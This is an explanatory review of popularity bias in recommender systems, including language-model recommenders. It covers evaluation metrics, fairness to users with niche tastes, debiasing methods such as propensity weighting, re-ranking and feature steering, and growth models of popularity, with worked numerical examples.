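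*LBR* (2026) describes a related problem, "amplification bias", in which recommenders that write out titles tend to generate items made up of high-probability words or word fragments. Suppose a system scores a title by the average log probability of its words. A one-word title with probability 0.1 scores −2.3. A three-word title whose first word has probability 0.1, and whose other words are certain to follow, scores −0.8, although both titles are equally likely. Such scoring favours titles with predictable wording, which are not necessarily those of popular items.

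### What language models bring from text

A general language model that recommends films without further training has no log of who watched what. Its information about films comes from text, and people write much more about famous films than obscure ones. This imbalance is a likely source of popularity bias in such models, but that is a conjecture.

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models have a weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders. Asking for less popular films, or making the model's choices more random, reduces the bias further. Several studies in the survey found that fine-tuning (further training on interaction data) makes the bias worse, so it can remove a language model's initial advantage.

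*LLM Biases* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Frequent items get more updates early in training, which gives their vectors a small advantage. The attention mechanism, which sets the weight of each part of the input, then turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. An item that scores 1 point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one that scores 3 points higher gets about 20 times the weight. The analysis uses a simplified training objective, so it shows how the effect can arise but not how much of the bias in working recommenders it explains.

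### Reward models

Some developers further train a language-model recommender with rewards. The model proposes items, a separate program scores them, and training makes high-scoring proposals more likely. The scores can come from a collaborative-filtering model.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, found that this narrowed the recommendations in all four settings they tested, which combined two Amazon product categories with two ways of coding items. The number of different items that the model ranked first for at least one user fell by 36–80%. They then split each score into two parts, the item's average score over many users and the current user's difference from that average, and trained separate models on each. The table gives the number of different first-ranked items when the codes came from item content:

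| Reward used in training | Beauty products | Sports products |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 840 |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 840 |
| Full score | 837 | 169 |
| Item's average score only | 32 | 15 |
| Score minus the item's average | 1,830 | 699 |

Training with a random reward changed almost nothing, so reward training alone does not cause the narrowing. The part of the score that does not depend on the user causes much of it. An item's average score tends to correlate with its popularity, but Li and colleagues treat the two as different quantities.

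When the scoring model ranked the beauty products directly, it put 3,407 different items first across the same users, so it does not by itself explain the bias towards popular items. A plausible explanation is that the language model learns most easily what earns a reward with everyone, and picks up individual differences more slowly.

Overall accuracy can stay nearly the same even when recommendations become less varied. On beauty products, the share of users whose actual next item was in the top ten barely moved, from 8.5% to 8.4%. Subtracting the average did not always restore the original variety. When each sports product had a single code of its own, the starting model ranked 463 different items first, compared with 168 for the full score and 266 for the corrected score.

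## Tests on recorded data: which users get worse recommendations

If recommenders favour popular items, people with rarer tastes should get worse recommendations than people who like hits. Researchers mostly test this on logs of past behaviour instead of on live platforms. They hide part of a log, train a recommender on the rest, and count how many of the hidden items it recommends. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on popularity bias and found that nearly all the evidence comes from such offline tests.

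### Hiding a fifth of the log

A typical test hides 20% of the interactions. Suppose a viewer has rated 25 films. The recommender learns from 20 of them, ranks all the other films in the catalogue, and offers the top ten. If two of the five hidden films come first and fourth on the list, researchers can score it in several ways:

- Precision is the share of the list that matches a hidden film, here 2 out of 10, or 20%.
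- Recall is the share of the hidden films that made the list, here 2 out of 5, or 40%.
- The hit rate is the share of users with at least one match, so this viewer counts as a success.
- NDCG gives more credit to matches near the top. A match in position r earns 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place and 0.43 for fourth. The total, 1.43, is then divided by the best possible total for five hidden films, 2.95, which gives 0.49.

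Some tests ignore the list and measure the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings of the hidden films.

### What counts as popularity bias

Some researchers use "popularity bias" to mean the skew in the training data. Others apply the term to recommendations, and Klimashevskaia and colleagues found two meanings among them. In the first, popular items are recommended more often than their popularity warrants. In the second, users who would enjoy niche items are recommended popular ones instead.

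A service can have skewed data and give individual listeners the wrong share of hits without over-representing hits overall. Suppose hits account for 60% of all plays, and the service fills 60% of every listener's list with hits. A listener whose history contains 10% hits then gets six times that share, and a listener whose history contains 90% gets too few.

Two common measures can also give conflicting results. Average recommendation popularity is the mean popularity of the items on a recommendation list. Popularity lift is that figure minus the mean popularity of the items in the user's history, divided by the history's mean. In the example below, a song's popularity is the share of all listeners who have played it, and Ana and Cleo get the same two recommendations.

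| | Ana | Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the songs in her history | 50%, 30%, 16% | 12%, 8%, 4% |
| Average of her history | 32% | 8% |
| Popularity of the recommended songs | 45%, 35% | 45%, 35% |
| Average recommendation popularity | 40% | 40% |
| Popularity lift | +25% | +400% |

Average recommendation popularity is the same for both, and only the lift measures how far Cleo's list is from what she usually plays. A group's lift depends on whether popularity is averaged across people before the lift is calculated or each person's lift is calculated first and then averaged. The two histories average 20% and the lists 40%, which gives a lift of 100%, but the mean of the two individual lifts is about 213%. Because lift is a ratio, a service that gives everyone the same list will always produce the largest lift for the people with the least popular histories.

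Miscalibration compares genres instead of popularity. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all genres, where p is a genre's share of the user's history and q is its share of the recommended list. The result is 0 if the shares match exactly, and 0.19 if the history is 80% rock and 20% pop but the list is half rock and half pop.

### Fans of hits and everyone else

Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, sorted MovieLens users by the share of the films they had rated that were among the most-rated 20%. They called the fifth of users with the lowest share "niche", the fifth with the highest share "blockbuster-focused", and the rest "diverse". Many of the algorithms they tested gave lists that were extremely concentrated on popular films, even to users interested in less popular ones. Mansoury and colleagues describe this as discrimination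 against those users.

*The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation*, a 2019 paper on film ratings from MovieLens and Yahoo, shows that most MovieLens users fall in between. On average, the films a typical user had rated had been rated by 10–15% of all users. The paper also shows that some algorithms amplify popularity much more than others.

According to *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022), about 83% of readers had histories in which at least a fifth of the books were unpopular. Most algorithms gave readers with niche or diverse tastes less accurate lists, made up mainly of popular books. The readers with the longest histories, who supply the most training data, had diverse tastes and read many unpopular books.

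*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) brings together results for music, films and anime. Each data set has 3,000 users, split into three equal groups by how strongly they favour popular items. The table shows the results for an algorithm that relies on the most similar users, as in the voting example with Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev.

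| | Least inclined to hits | Middle | Most inclined to hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music (Last.fm): error, scale 1–1,000 | 54.3 | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| Films (MovieLens): error, scale 1–5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Anime (MyAnimeList): error, scale 1–10 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Music: popularity lift | 52% | 82% | 80% |
| Films: popularity lift | 64% | 37% | 20% |
| Anime: popularity lift | 74% | 22% | 8% |

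The group with the least interest in hits had the largest error in all three data sets, and the same was true for a form of matrix factorisation. The differences are statistically significant but small for films and anime, at 0.08 of a star and 0.06 of a point between the groups with the least and most interest in hits. In music, the middle group had the smallest error, and with matrix factorisation the error for fans of hits was almost as large as for niche listeners (41.1 against 42.5, with 34.0 for the middle group). These figures measure how well the algorithms predicted ratings for items that people had already chosen, so they do not show how good the recommendation lists were.

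Kowald attributes the odd pattern of lift in music to repeated listening. Suppose 2% of listeners know a band and 50% know a star, and someone has played the band 99 times and the star once. Popularity lift counts each artist once, so the average popularity of this person's history is 26%. If it weighted artists by plays, the average would be about 2.5%, and the same recommendations would show a far greater lift.

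### The same algorithm with and without bias

In the film and book studies, only some algorithms recommended more popular items more often. An earlier music study by Kowald's group found that every algorithm did this, and found no clear difference between groups of users. In the doctoral thesis *Bias in book recommendation*, Daniil (2026) reran the three analyses with 11 algorithms and swapped their data, user groups and test rules.

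The studies differed most in which items the algorithms could choose from. The film study allowed every film the user had not rated in the training data, the book study allowed all books, and the music study allowed only the artists held out of that listener's history. The table gives the correlation between an item's popularity and how often it was recommended, averaged over all 11 algorithms.

| Items the algorithm could recommend | Films | Music | Books |
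|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user's hidden items | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Everything not in the user's training data | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Everything | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

Suppose a listener has eight hidden artists and the list has ten places. If only hidden artists can be recommended, any algorithm will recommend all eight. How often an artist is recommended then depends mainly on how many people listened to that artist, so the correlation between popularity and recommendation frequency describes the data more than the algorithm. Kowald's 2025 synthesis takes its correlation for music from the earlier studies, so that correlation is weak evidence of bias in the algorithms, though the rating errors do not have this problem.

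Changing which artists compete for recommendation can even reverse the result. On Last.fm, one form of matrix factorisation raised the popularity of what listeners got by 17–30% when only hidden artists competed. When it could choose any artist the listener had not played in the training data, it lowered popularity by 79–91%. This drop is hardly a success for niche music, because the lists contained almost none of the hidden artists. Daniil used the software's default settings, and better tuning might have changed both figures.

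Other algorithms produced useful lists under the more realistic rule. These are the Last.fm results for the fifth of listeners with the smallest share of popular artists in their histories and the fifth with the largest:

| Algorithm | Lift, niche | Lift, hit fans | NDCG, niche | NDCG, hit fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian personalised ranking | +581% | +214% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Variational autoencoder (a neural network) | +119% | +133% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
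| Weighted matrix factorisation | −8% | −20% | 0.31 | 0.28 |

With Bayesian personalised ranking, niche listeners got lists half as accurate as those of hit fans. Weighted matrix factorisation, which gives unplayed items a low weight, was about equally accurate for the groups and did not push listeners towards hits. The autoencoder gave niche listeners their most accurate lists, but it recommended music more than twice as popular as what they had played. A smaller accuracy gap between groups therefore does not necessarily mean the most accurate lists for niche listeners.

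The results also depend on how researchers group users. When Daniil grouped listeners by the share of popular artists in their histories, the lift with an algorithm called Poisson factorisation was 120% for niche listeners and 87% for hit fans. The music study had grouped them by a "mainstreaminess" score, which compares each listener with everyone in the full Last.fm data. With those groups, the lift was 66% for niche listeners and 122% for hit fans.

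Small software settings had similar effects. One algorithm recommends books that similar readers rated highly, and a setting determines how many of those readers must have rated a book before it can appear. Raising the minimum from one to two changed the lift on book ratings from −18% to +67%, probably because a single enthusiastic reader could no longer put an obscure book at the top. One of the two software packages Daniil tested does not let users change this setting. For another algorithm, a matrix factorisation with fixed terms for users and items, one package gave a lift of +47% and the other −40% on the same data. All of these versions were weak recommenders, as they recommended very few of the hidden books.

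### Users who are harder to predict

An algorithm may score lower for niche users because their choices are harder to predict, rather than because it serves them badly. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (Xu, Ding and Li, 2026) estimates the best accuracy that any method could reach as e^(−S), where S is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a person's next choice is. If a listener is equally likely to play any of ten songs next, S is ln 10 and the estimate is 1 in 10. With 50 equally likely songs, it is 1 in 50.

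To check the estimate, Xu and colleagues ranked 11 data sets by predictability and by the accuracy of the best of many trained models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. They then split each data set's users into two groups by the average popularity of the items they had chosen. Users who preferred less popular items were generally less predictable, and the best model had a lower hit rate for them. Users who chose more long-tail items were also less predictable.

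Even an ideal recommender might therefore do worse for niche users, which weakens the charge of unfairness but does not remove it. On Last.fm, accuracy for niche listeners was 0.24 with one algorithm and 0.45 with another, so much of the first algorithm's shortfall was avoidable. The estimate is also limited because it comes from each user's past sequence of choices, and someone who mostly saw hits will have a more predictable past than someone who had to search.

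When Xu and colleagues could add only a limited amount of training data, data from predictable users improved accuracy more than data from randomly chosen users. Predictable users tend to prefer popular items, so a company that favored their data would probably skew its training data further toward those items.

### Hidden plays come from past exposure

An offline test can count a recommendation as correct only if the user has already found the item. In the earlier example of a music service with 1,000 listeners, 300 people would like Harbour and 100 would like Quarry, but the log contains 270 plays of Harbour and 10 of Quarry, because far more people had seen Harbour. Hiding a fifth of the plays puts 54 plays of Harbour and 2 of Quarry in the test data.

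Suppose one recommender offers Quarry to exactly the 100 listeners who would like it, and another offers Harbour to 100 listeners picked at random, only about 30 of whom would like it. In the test, the first recommender gets 2 hits and the second gets about 5. The worse recommender scores higher because so few people had a chance to play Quarry.

Choosing the hidden interactions at random does not help, as Islam and colleagues point out, because they still come from the same skewed log. A better test asks people about items they did not choose. Islam and colleagues used three of the few public data sets that allow this:

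- For Coat, 290 people each rated 24 coats of their own choice, which serve as training data, and 16 random coats for the test.
- For Yahoo! R3, 5,400 people rated ten random songs each.
- KuaiRec contains records of 1,411 users of the video app Kuaishou who watched nearly all of the same 3,327 videos.

These tests remove most of the advantage that past exposure gives to popular items, but they are small, and rating a coat on request is different from buying one.

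### Three films for 500 viewers

A list of the most popular films is hard to beat in an offline test, especially for people with little or no history. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii, 2026) compared five methods on 500 such viewers, and a popularity list did best. It gave 26.8% of them at least one film they liked in the top ten. The most elaborate method fetched films whose descriptions resembled the viewer's profile and then reranked them with a language model. It did this for only 0.8% of viewers, compared with 2.3% for films drawn at random.

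The reranker put only three different films in first place, for 245, 129 and 126 viewers. It is a small model (22 million parameters) trained to match web searches with passages of text, so this result is weak evidence about the large language models in current use. Most of the concentration came from the previous step, which fetched the candidates and already had only four different films in first place. The popularity list was even less personal, because it gave every viewer the same film first.

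Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii mainly blame the fetching step, which found 10.9% of the relevant films in its top 200, compared with 60.9% for the simpler methods. The 60.9% figure cannot be right for all the simpler methods, because one of them picked films at random, and 200 random picks from a catalogue of 49,157 films would contain about 0.4% of the relevant ones. However that figure is interpreted, the fetched candidates were poor, as they succeeded for only 1.1% of viewers before reranking.

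A recommender can suggest the same few films to everyone for reasons other than popularity bias. Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii examined 50 errors and attributed 19 to crude matching of genre words and 13 to a tendency to favor films with many tags. Only 11 involved very popular films.

### How skewed the benchmarks are

The public data sets that researchers use differ greatly in how unequal they are. Islam and colleagues counted the training interactions in the three sets with random or near-complete test data:

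| Data set | Items | Share of items that hold 80% of interactions | Interactions held by the top 25% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec (short videos) | 10,728 | 21.1% | 85.3% |
| Yahoo! R3 (songs) | 1,000 | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| Coat (coats) | 300 | 54.5% | 52.3% |

KuaiRec comes close to the 80/20 rule, but views on Kuaishou itself are much more unequal. In the count of 248 million new videos described earlier, the top 20% had 98.4% of the views. With only about 10,000 videos, KuaiRec leaves out most of those that hardly anyone watches. The difference is larger still in music, where at most about 1% of tracks account for 80% of streams worldwide. An algorithm that does well with rare items in these benchmarks has therefore not been tested on the rarest items on a real platform.

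Two equally skewed data sets can give opposite results. Daniil took a real data set, kept the record of who had rated which book, and replaced the ratings with invented ones. When popular books got high ratings, the algorithm based on similar readers produced a lift of about 600%. When popular books got low ratings, the lift was between −13% and −36%.

Some versions of the algorithm also used readers with opposite tastes and treated their dislike of a book as a reason to recommend it. Since everyone disliked the popular books, this pushed those books up the lists and raised the lift to between 150% and 190%. In the real data, popular items had slightly higher ratings on MovieLens and in the book data, but lower ratings on the review site Epinions.

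## Methods that give less popular items more exposure, and what they cost

Researchers have published many methods for reducing popularity bias, usually called "debiasing". Some change the training data, some change the training process, and others adjust a trained model or its recommendation lists. Most lose some accuracy in offline tests. Part of that loss may come from the tests, which undervalue recommendations of little-seen items.

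### Adding invented ratings

*EquiRate* (Gulsoy et al., 2025) adds made-up ratings to less popular items before training. It defines the head as the most-rated items that together hold 20% of all ratings, and the tail as every other item. In the paper's small example, item A has seven of the 16 ratings, C and D have three each, B has two and E has one. The 20% threshold is 3.2 ratings, so A alone is the head.

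One version of the method raises each tail item's number of ratings towards the average for head items, 7 here. B gets five new ratings, C and D get four each, and E gets six. A milder version uses the average for all items, 3.2, as the target and adds only one rating to B and two to E. A setting between 0 and 1 scales down the number of ratings added. The program assigns each new rating to a random user who has not rated the item. The rating's value can be an average, such as that user's mean rating, a recommender's prediction, or a random number near the user's average.

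On real data this can take far more invented ratings than real ones. In the MovieLens set of a million ratings, the 111 head films have about 1,800 ratings each, and raising all the other films 90% of the way to that level takes roughly five million invented ratings. This increased the share of tail films that appeared in at least one user's top ten from 15% to 74%, and lowered NDCG from 0.620 to 0.556. A gentler version, which raised films halfway to the level of the least-rated head film, put 35% of tail films in at least one top ten and lowered NDCG by less than 2%.

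### Weighting by the chance of being seen

A developer can also leave the data alone and count some interactions more than others during training. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each recorded interaction by the chance that the system would record it. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 listeners, that chance is the share of listeners who saw the song:

| Song | Recorded plays | Chance of being seen | Weight per play | Weighted plays | Typical random error |
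|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 270 | 90% | 1.1 | 300 | ±6 |
| Lantern | 60 | 30% | 3.3 | 200 | ±22 |
| Quarry | 10 | 10% | 10 | 100 | ±30 |

The weighted plays match the number of listeners who would like each song. The weighting works in general because an entry with a one-in-ten chance of being logged counts ten times when it appears, so on average it counts once.

The drawback is larger random error, shown in the last column. If the service drew its audiences again with the same probabilities, Quarry's plays would typically vary by about 3, which the weight turns into an error of about 30 listeners. The typical error is 30% for Quarry's estimate and 2% for Harbour's. Weighting reduces bias but increases variance, which statisticians call a bias-variance trade-off.

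Platforms often do not know how likely an item was to be seen, so they commonly use its popularity as a stand-in and weight each interaction by the inverse of that popularity. An interaction with an item that has 10 interactions then counts 1,000 times as much as one with an item that has 10,000. Both items get the same total weight, which removes the popular item's advantage. But the choices of 10 people, one of which may be an accidental click, now count as much as those of 10,000 people, and a few fake clicks can have the same influence. By a standard formula for effective sample size, an average over these 10,010 weighted interactions is about as reliable as one over 40 equally weighted interactions.

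The stand-in also attributes every difference in popularity to exposure. Dividing Harbour's plays by 270 and Quarry's by 10 would make the two songs look equally well liked, although three times as many listeners like Harbour as like Quarry.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, tested the weights on a small MovieLens data set in which they had filled in every missing rating. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones, as on a real site, where people rarely rate films they dislike. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. The ordinary calculation on the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better because few low ratings had been revealed. The weighted calculation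 gave 0.102 and 0.026.

In that test the researchers had set the chances themselves, so the weights were exact. When users choose what to rate, a developer has to estimate the chances. A variant that divides by the sum of the weights usually gives steadier estimates but is slightly biased. For training, Schnabel and colleagues divide each squared error in matrix factorisation by the chance of observing that rating, and report substantially better predictions on real data.

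### Changing what the model learns

Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2020), in *Connecting User and Item Perspectives in Popularity Debiasing for Collaborative Recommendation*, make two changes to training. They balance the pairs of items used for training so that the chosen item is the less popular one in half of them. They also add a penalty that grows with the correlation between an item's scores and its popularity. On films and online courses, they report small losses in accuracy and important gains in novelty and in the share of the catalogue recommended.

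Causal models are designed to separate a listener's taste from conformity, the tendency to choose something because others have. Gulsoy et al. describe one such method, Popularity-bias Deconfounding and Adjusting, which removes the effect of popularity during training and adds back a chosen amount when ranking items. In a simplified version, the model predicts plays by multiplying taste by a popularity factor. Suppose a listener's taste scores are 0.3 for Harbour and 0.4 for Quarry, and the popularity factors are 2 and 1. The products, 0.6 and 0.4, fit a log in which Harbour has more plays. Ranking by taste alone puts Quarry first. Quarry also ranks first if Harbour's factor is reduced to 1.2, because Harbour then scores 0.36 and Quarry 0.40.

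The log records only the outcome, so how a model separates taste from conformity depends on its assumptions. If Harbour is popular because it is a better song, removing the popularity factor also removes information about quality. *Popularity bias reduction in multi-criteria recommender systems* (2026) lists complexity and difficulty scaling as the main drawbacks of causal methods.

### Re-ranking the finished list

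Re-ranking changes the order of a trained model's recommendations without changing the model. *From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026) uses one of the simplest rules, inverse popularity ranking, as a benchmark. This rule divides an item's score by 1 + αρ, where ρ is the item's popularity relative to the most popular item and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the model gives a listener scores of 0.80 for Harbour, 0.60 for Lantern and 0.50 for Quarry, and the songs have 270, 60 and 10 plays. With α at 0.5, the scores become 0.53, 0.54 and 0.49, so Lantern moves into first place. With α at 1, they become 0.40, 0.49 and 0.48, and Harbour drops to last.

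The re-ranker FA\*IR requires a minimum share of unpopular items from the top of the list down to any position, so they cannot all be at the bottom. Another re-ranker, xQuAD, balances each item's score against the list's mix of popular and unpopular items, taking the user's preferences into account.

Gulsoy et al. compared several methods on the same recommender, a variational autoencoder, using top-ten lists. EqBal-RS adjusts item weights during training to even out the model's errors on popular and unpopular items. The "multiplicative penalty" re-ranks items by multiplying each score by a weight that favours unpopular items. "Tail places" is the share of list places that went to tail items, and "tail reached" is the share of tail items that appeared in at least one list.

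| Method | MovieLens: NDCG | Tail places | Tail reached | Douban books: NDCG | Tail places | Tail reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.620 | 30% | 15% | 0.283 | 8% | 2% |
| EquiRate, 90% of the way to the head | 0.556 | 42% | 74% | 0.189 | 66% | 66% |
| EqBal-RS | 0.483 | 61% | 20% | 0.235 | 86% | 9% |
| xQuAD | 0.568 | 63% | 17% | 0.227 | 58% | 3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 0.309 | 99% | 40% | 0.139 | 79% | 6% |

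Tail items hold 80% of the ratings in these data sets by definition, so recommendation lists that matched past behaviour would give them about 80% of the places. The uncorrected model gave them far less. On MovieLens, the multiplicative penalty gave them more than 80% but halved NDCG.

The two measures of exposure can give very different results. On Douban, xQuAD raised the tail's share of places from 8% to 58% but recommended only 3% of tail books. It replaced the biggest hits with a small group of other books, probably because a re-ranker can only promote items that the model already scores fairly well. EquiRate recommended two thirds of the tail books, but NDCG fell by a third and another accuracy measure fell by more than half.

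Accuracy does not always fall. On Yelp, where users have rated only about 12 businesses each, another version of EquiRate raised NDCG from 0.046 to 0.057 and the tail's share of places from 7% to 69%. A second accuracy measure stayed the same.

Gulsoy et al. combine accuracy with four other qualities in one score, and their method scores highest on all three data sets. One of the four is novelty, the share of recommended items that the user has not rated. They count a recommendation as correct if the user has rated the item, so novelty tends to rise whenever accuracy falls. The separate figures for each quality are therefore more informative than the combined score.

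### Steering the model's internal features

PopSteer changes a trained model's picture of the user. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced it, and their 2026 paper refined it. They apply it to SASRec, a model that reads a user's past items in order and condenses them into a vector. The refined version works in four steps:

1. A second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, learns to rebuild the user vector from a much larger set of internal units, or neurons, of which only about 50 may be active at once. This limit pushes each neuron towards a single recognisable feature.
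2. The researchers feed the model invented users whose histories contain only items from the most popular 10%, and others whose histories contain only the least popular 10%.
3. For each neuron they calculate Cohen's d, the difference between its average activity for the two groups divided by the typical spread. If a neuron averages 2.0 for fans of hits and 0.5 for fans of rare items, with a spread of 0.5, its d is 3.
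4. For real users, they turn down the neurons with a high positive d and turn up those with a strongly negative one. The change is proportional to d. If the largest d is 6 and the chosen strength is 2, a neuron with a d of 3 moves by 2 × 3/6 = 1 standard deviation.

The autoencoder then rebuilds the user vector, and the recommender scores items with it as usual. The original model needs no retraining.

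In the 2025 tests, the Gini coefficient of recommendations on MovieLens fell from 0.75 to 0.67, and NDCG fell by 5%. On the music data set Last.fm, Gini fell from 0.59 to 0.48 and NDCG by 3%. Random noise in the same neurons reduced accuracy about as much but left Gini almost unchanged, so the drop in Gini came from choosing the right direction for each neuron.

PopSteer's advantage was much smaller on Yelp. In 2026, Ahmadov and Mansoury counted the items that appeared in at least five recommendation lists. PopSteer reached 36% of the Yelp catalogue, compared with 34% for adding noise. At one setting, randomly chosen neurons did slightly better than the ones PopSteer selected. Inverse popularity ranking spread exposure further than PopSteer but lost more accuracy.

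The features capture more than popularity. In the master's thesis *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov gives the example of a neuron that responds to action films, which tend to be popular. Turning it down would also give action fans fewer action films. In the 2026 tests, turning down the popular neurons reduced accuracy sooner and more sharply than turning up the others.

### A uniform push or each user's own appetite

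Most of these methods push every user towards less popular items, including people who like hits. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Amsterdam and Amazon Music, instead aims to match each user's taste for popular items.

Their method, SPREE, also uses invented fans of hits and of rare items to find a direction inside the model that corresponds to popularity. It then moves each user along that direction by an amount that depends on the share of the user's past items that are no more popular than the middle item of the recommended list. If the share is one half, the list matches the user's past items in popularity, and SPREE doesn't move the user. If the share is higher, the list is too popular and SPREE moves the user away from the hits. If it is lower, the list is too obscure and SPREE moves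 the user towards them. Cleo's songs were all less popular than the recommended ones, so her share is 100%, 50 points too high. Ana's share is two thirds, 17 points too high, so SPREE would move her a third as far. In practice, a small model estimates these gaps from the recommender's internal activity.

Schirmer and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing the popularity of a user's past items with that of the recommended items at several points of the distribution. A score of 0 means a perfect match. They used lists of 100 items and the strongest setting that lowered NDCG by no more than 10%.

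| Data | No correction | Same push for everyone | Adjusted to each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare check-ins in Tokyo | 0.210 | 0.509 | 0.200 |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 0.211 | 0.434 | 0.176 |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 0.418 | 0.378 | 0.382 |

On RateBeer, a beer review site, the individual adjustment reduced the mismatch from 0.321 to 0.293, while the uniform push increased it. PopSteer and inverse popularity ranking did not reduce it either.

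The uniform push did badly because, in three of the four data sets, the items in the uncorrected lists were already less popular on average than the items users had chosen. This contrasts with the studies in which niche users got too many popular items. Part of the difference may be due to list length, since a list of 100 has to go well beyond the most popular items.

Matching users' tastes does little to increase the exposure of less popular items as a whole. The average popularity of SPREE's recommendations hardly changed, because it moved hits from some users to others. An artist with few listeners might reach a more suitable audience but not necessarily a larger one.

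A user's history is also an imperfect guide to their tastes. If a platform has mostly shown someone hits, their history will be mostly hits, and a system that matches that history will keep recommending them. Gulsoy et al. also object that an earlier matching method counts every rated item as a sign of interest, even when the rating is very low. One alternative measure counts only the items that a user rated above their own average.

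### The case for leaving popularity in

Klimashevskaia and colleagues argue that recommending popular items is not unfair in itself, because popularity partly reflects quality and broad appeal. They note that the *New York Times* bestseller list does the same for books. A shop may also earn most from its bestsellers.

Popular items are especially useful for new users. A service that knows nothing about someone can ask them to rate well-known films, because they have probably seen some. These ratings give limited information about the person's taste, since most people like popular films.

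Familiar items can also build trust. Users cannot judge whether a system understands their taste from a list of only unknown titles, so including a few known ones may help. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that adding some unpersonalised popular items is not uncommon in industry, but warn that success with popular items may be short-lived. For example, celebrity gossip can bring a news site many clicks but do little to keep readers over the longer term.

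How much exposure an unpopular item should get depends on the aim. Boratto and colleagues distinguish between giving every item the same chance of being recommended and giving it the same chance of reaching the people who want it. Suppose a service has 200 recommendation slots to divide between two songs, Harbour, which 300 listeners would like, and Quarry, which 100 would like. Under the first aim, each song gets 100 slots, enough to reach everyone who would like Quarry but only a third of those who would like Harbour. Under the second, Harbour gets 150 slots and Quarry 50, enough to reach half of each song's potential listeners. Boratto and colleagues suggest the first aim for sensitive cases such as loans or recommendations of people, and the second where a platform wants recommendations to reflect real differences in demand.

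### What users think of corrected lists

In their review, Klimashevskaia and colleagues found very few studies with users or field tests. Most of the papers they examined treat recommending popular items as harmful in itself and do not examine when it becomes a problem in a particular service. The experiments with EquiRate, PopSteer and SPREE also used only recorded data, so no user saw the corrected lists.

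The little evidence from users suggests caution about promoting less popular items too heavily. Klimashevskaia and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Ekstrand and co-authors to support the point that obscure recommendations can fail to interest people and leave them less satisfied. Boratto and colleagues cite work on tourism in which users accepted recommendations more readily when the lists kept a certain degree of popularity. Neither finding shows how users would respond to a moderate correction.

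## How popularity feeds on itself: growth models, the Music Lab experiment and simulations

Offline tests use a fixed log of past plays, but on a working platform the log keeps growing, and songs get some of their new plays because they are already popular. Long before the web, economists described two growth processes that can make popularity very unequal even when no song is better than any other.

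### Simon's process

The American economist Herbert Simon published a growth model in 1955. Applied to music, each new play goes to a new song with a fixed probability a. Otherwise it goes to an existing song, with a probability proportional to the plays that song already has. Suppose a is 14% and a service has recorded 100 plays, 50 of them for the song Harbour. The next play goes to a new song with a probability of 14% and to Harbour with a probability of 0.86 × 0.5, or 43%.

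The tail exponent follows in three steps:

1. After n plays in total, a song with x plays gets the next one with probability (1 − a) × x/n. On average, its plays therefore grow in proportion to n^(1 − a).
2. A song that first appeared at play number s now has about (n/s)^(1 − a) plays. It has more than x plays if s is below n × x^(−1/(1 − a)).
3. New songs appear at a steady rate, so the share of songs that appeared early enough to have more than x plays is x^(−1/(1 − a)).

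This is a power law with α = 1/(1 − a). If the probability a is 14%, α is 1.16, the exponent of the 80/20 rule. Under this power law, the top fraction p holds a share of p^a, so the top fifth holds 0.2^0.14, or 80%. In the process itself, the top fifth holds slightly more, about 84%, because plays come in whole numbers.

A probability of 14% also means one new song for every seven plays, so the average song has only seven plays. The random sample of YouTube videos averaged 5,868 views, which corresponds to a probability of 0.017%. At that value Simon's process leaves about half the videos with a single view, but the median in the sample was 35. The process also favours older songs too strongly, because a song's expected plays depend only on when it appeared.

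### Gibrat's process

Robert Gibrat proposed a different process in 1932 to explain the sizes of companies. In each period, every item grows or shrinks by a random percentage that does not depend on its size. Suppose many songs start with 100 plays a week, and each week a song's plays either rise by half or fall by a third, with equal chances. The natural logarithm of its plays moves up or down by 0.405 each week. After many weeks, the logarithm is a sum of many independent steps, which follows a normal distribution, so the plays follow a lognormal distribution.

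Inequality keeps growing even though every song has the same prospects. The lognormal's σ is 0.405 times the square root of the number of weeks. It reaches 1.68, the value for the 80/20 rule, after 17 weeks. After 62 weeks it reaches 3.2, the value that fits the YouTube sample.

Sinha and Pan link lognormal popularity to people choosing independently, based on their own view of quality, and power-law tails to people influencing one another. But the shape of a distribution is weak evidence for either cause. Gibrat's process produces a lognormal and Simon's produces a power law, yet in both, a song with twice the plays gains twice as many new ones on average.

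Miotto, Kantz and Altmann (2017), in *Stochastic dynamics and the predictability of big hits in online videos*, used the daily views of more than 10 million YouTube videos to test the assumption, shared by the standard growth models, that a video gains views in proportion to those it already has. This held on average, but individual videos strayed from the average much further than those models allow. Among videos with about 500 views after three days, for example, the next day's gains were themselves heavy-tailed.

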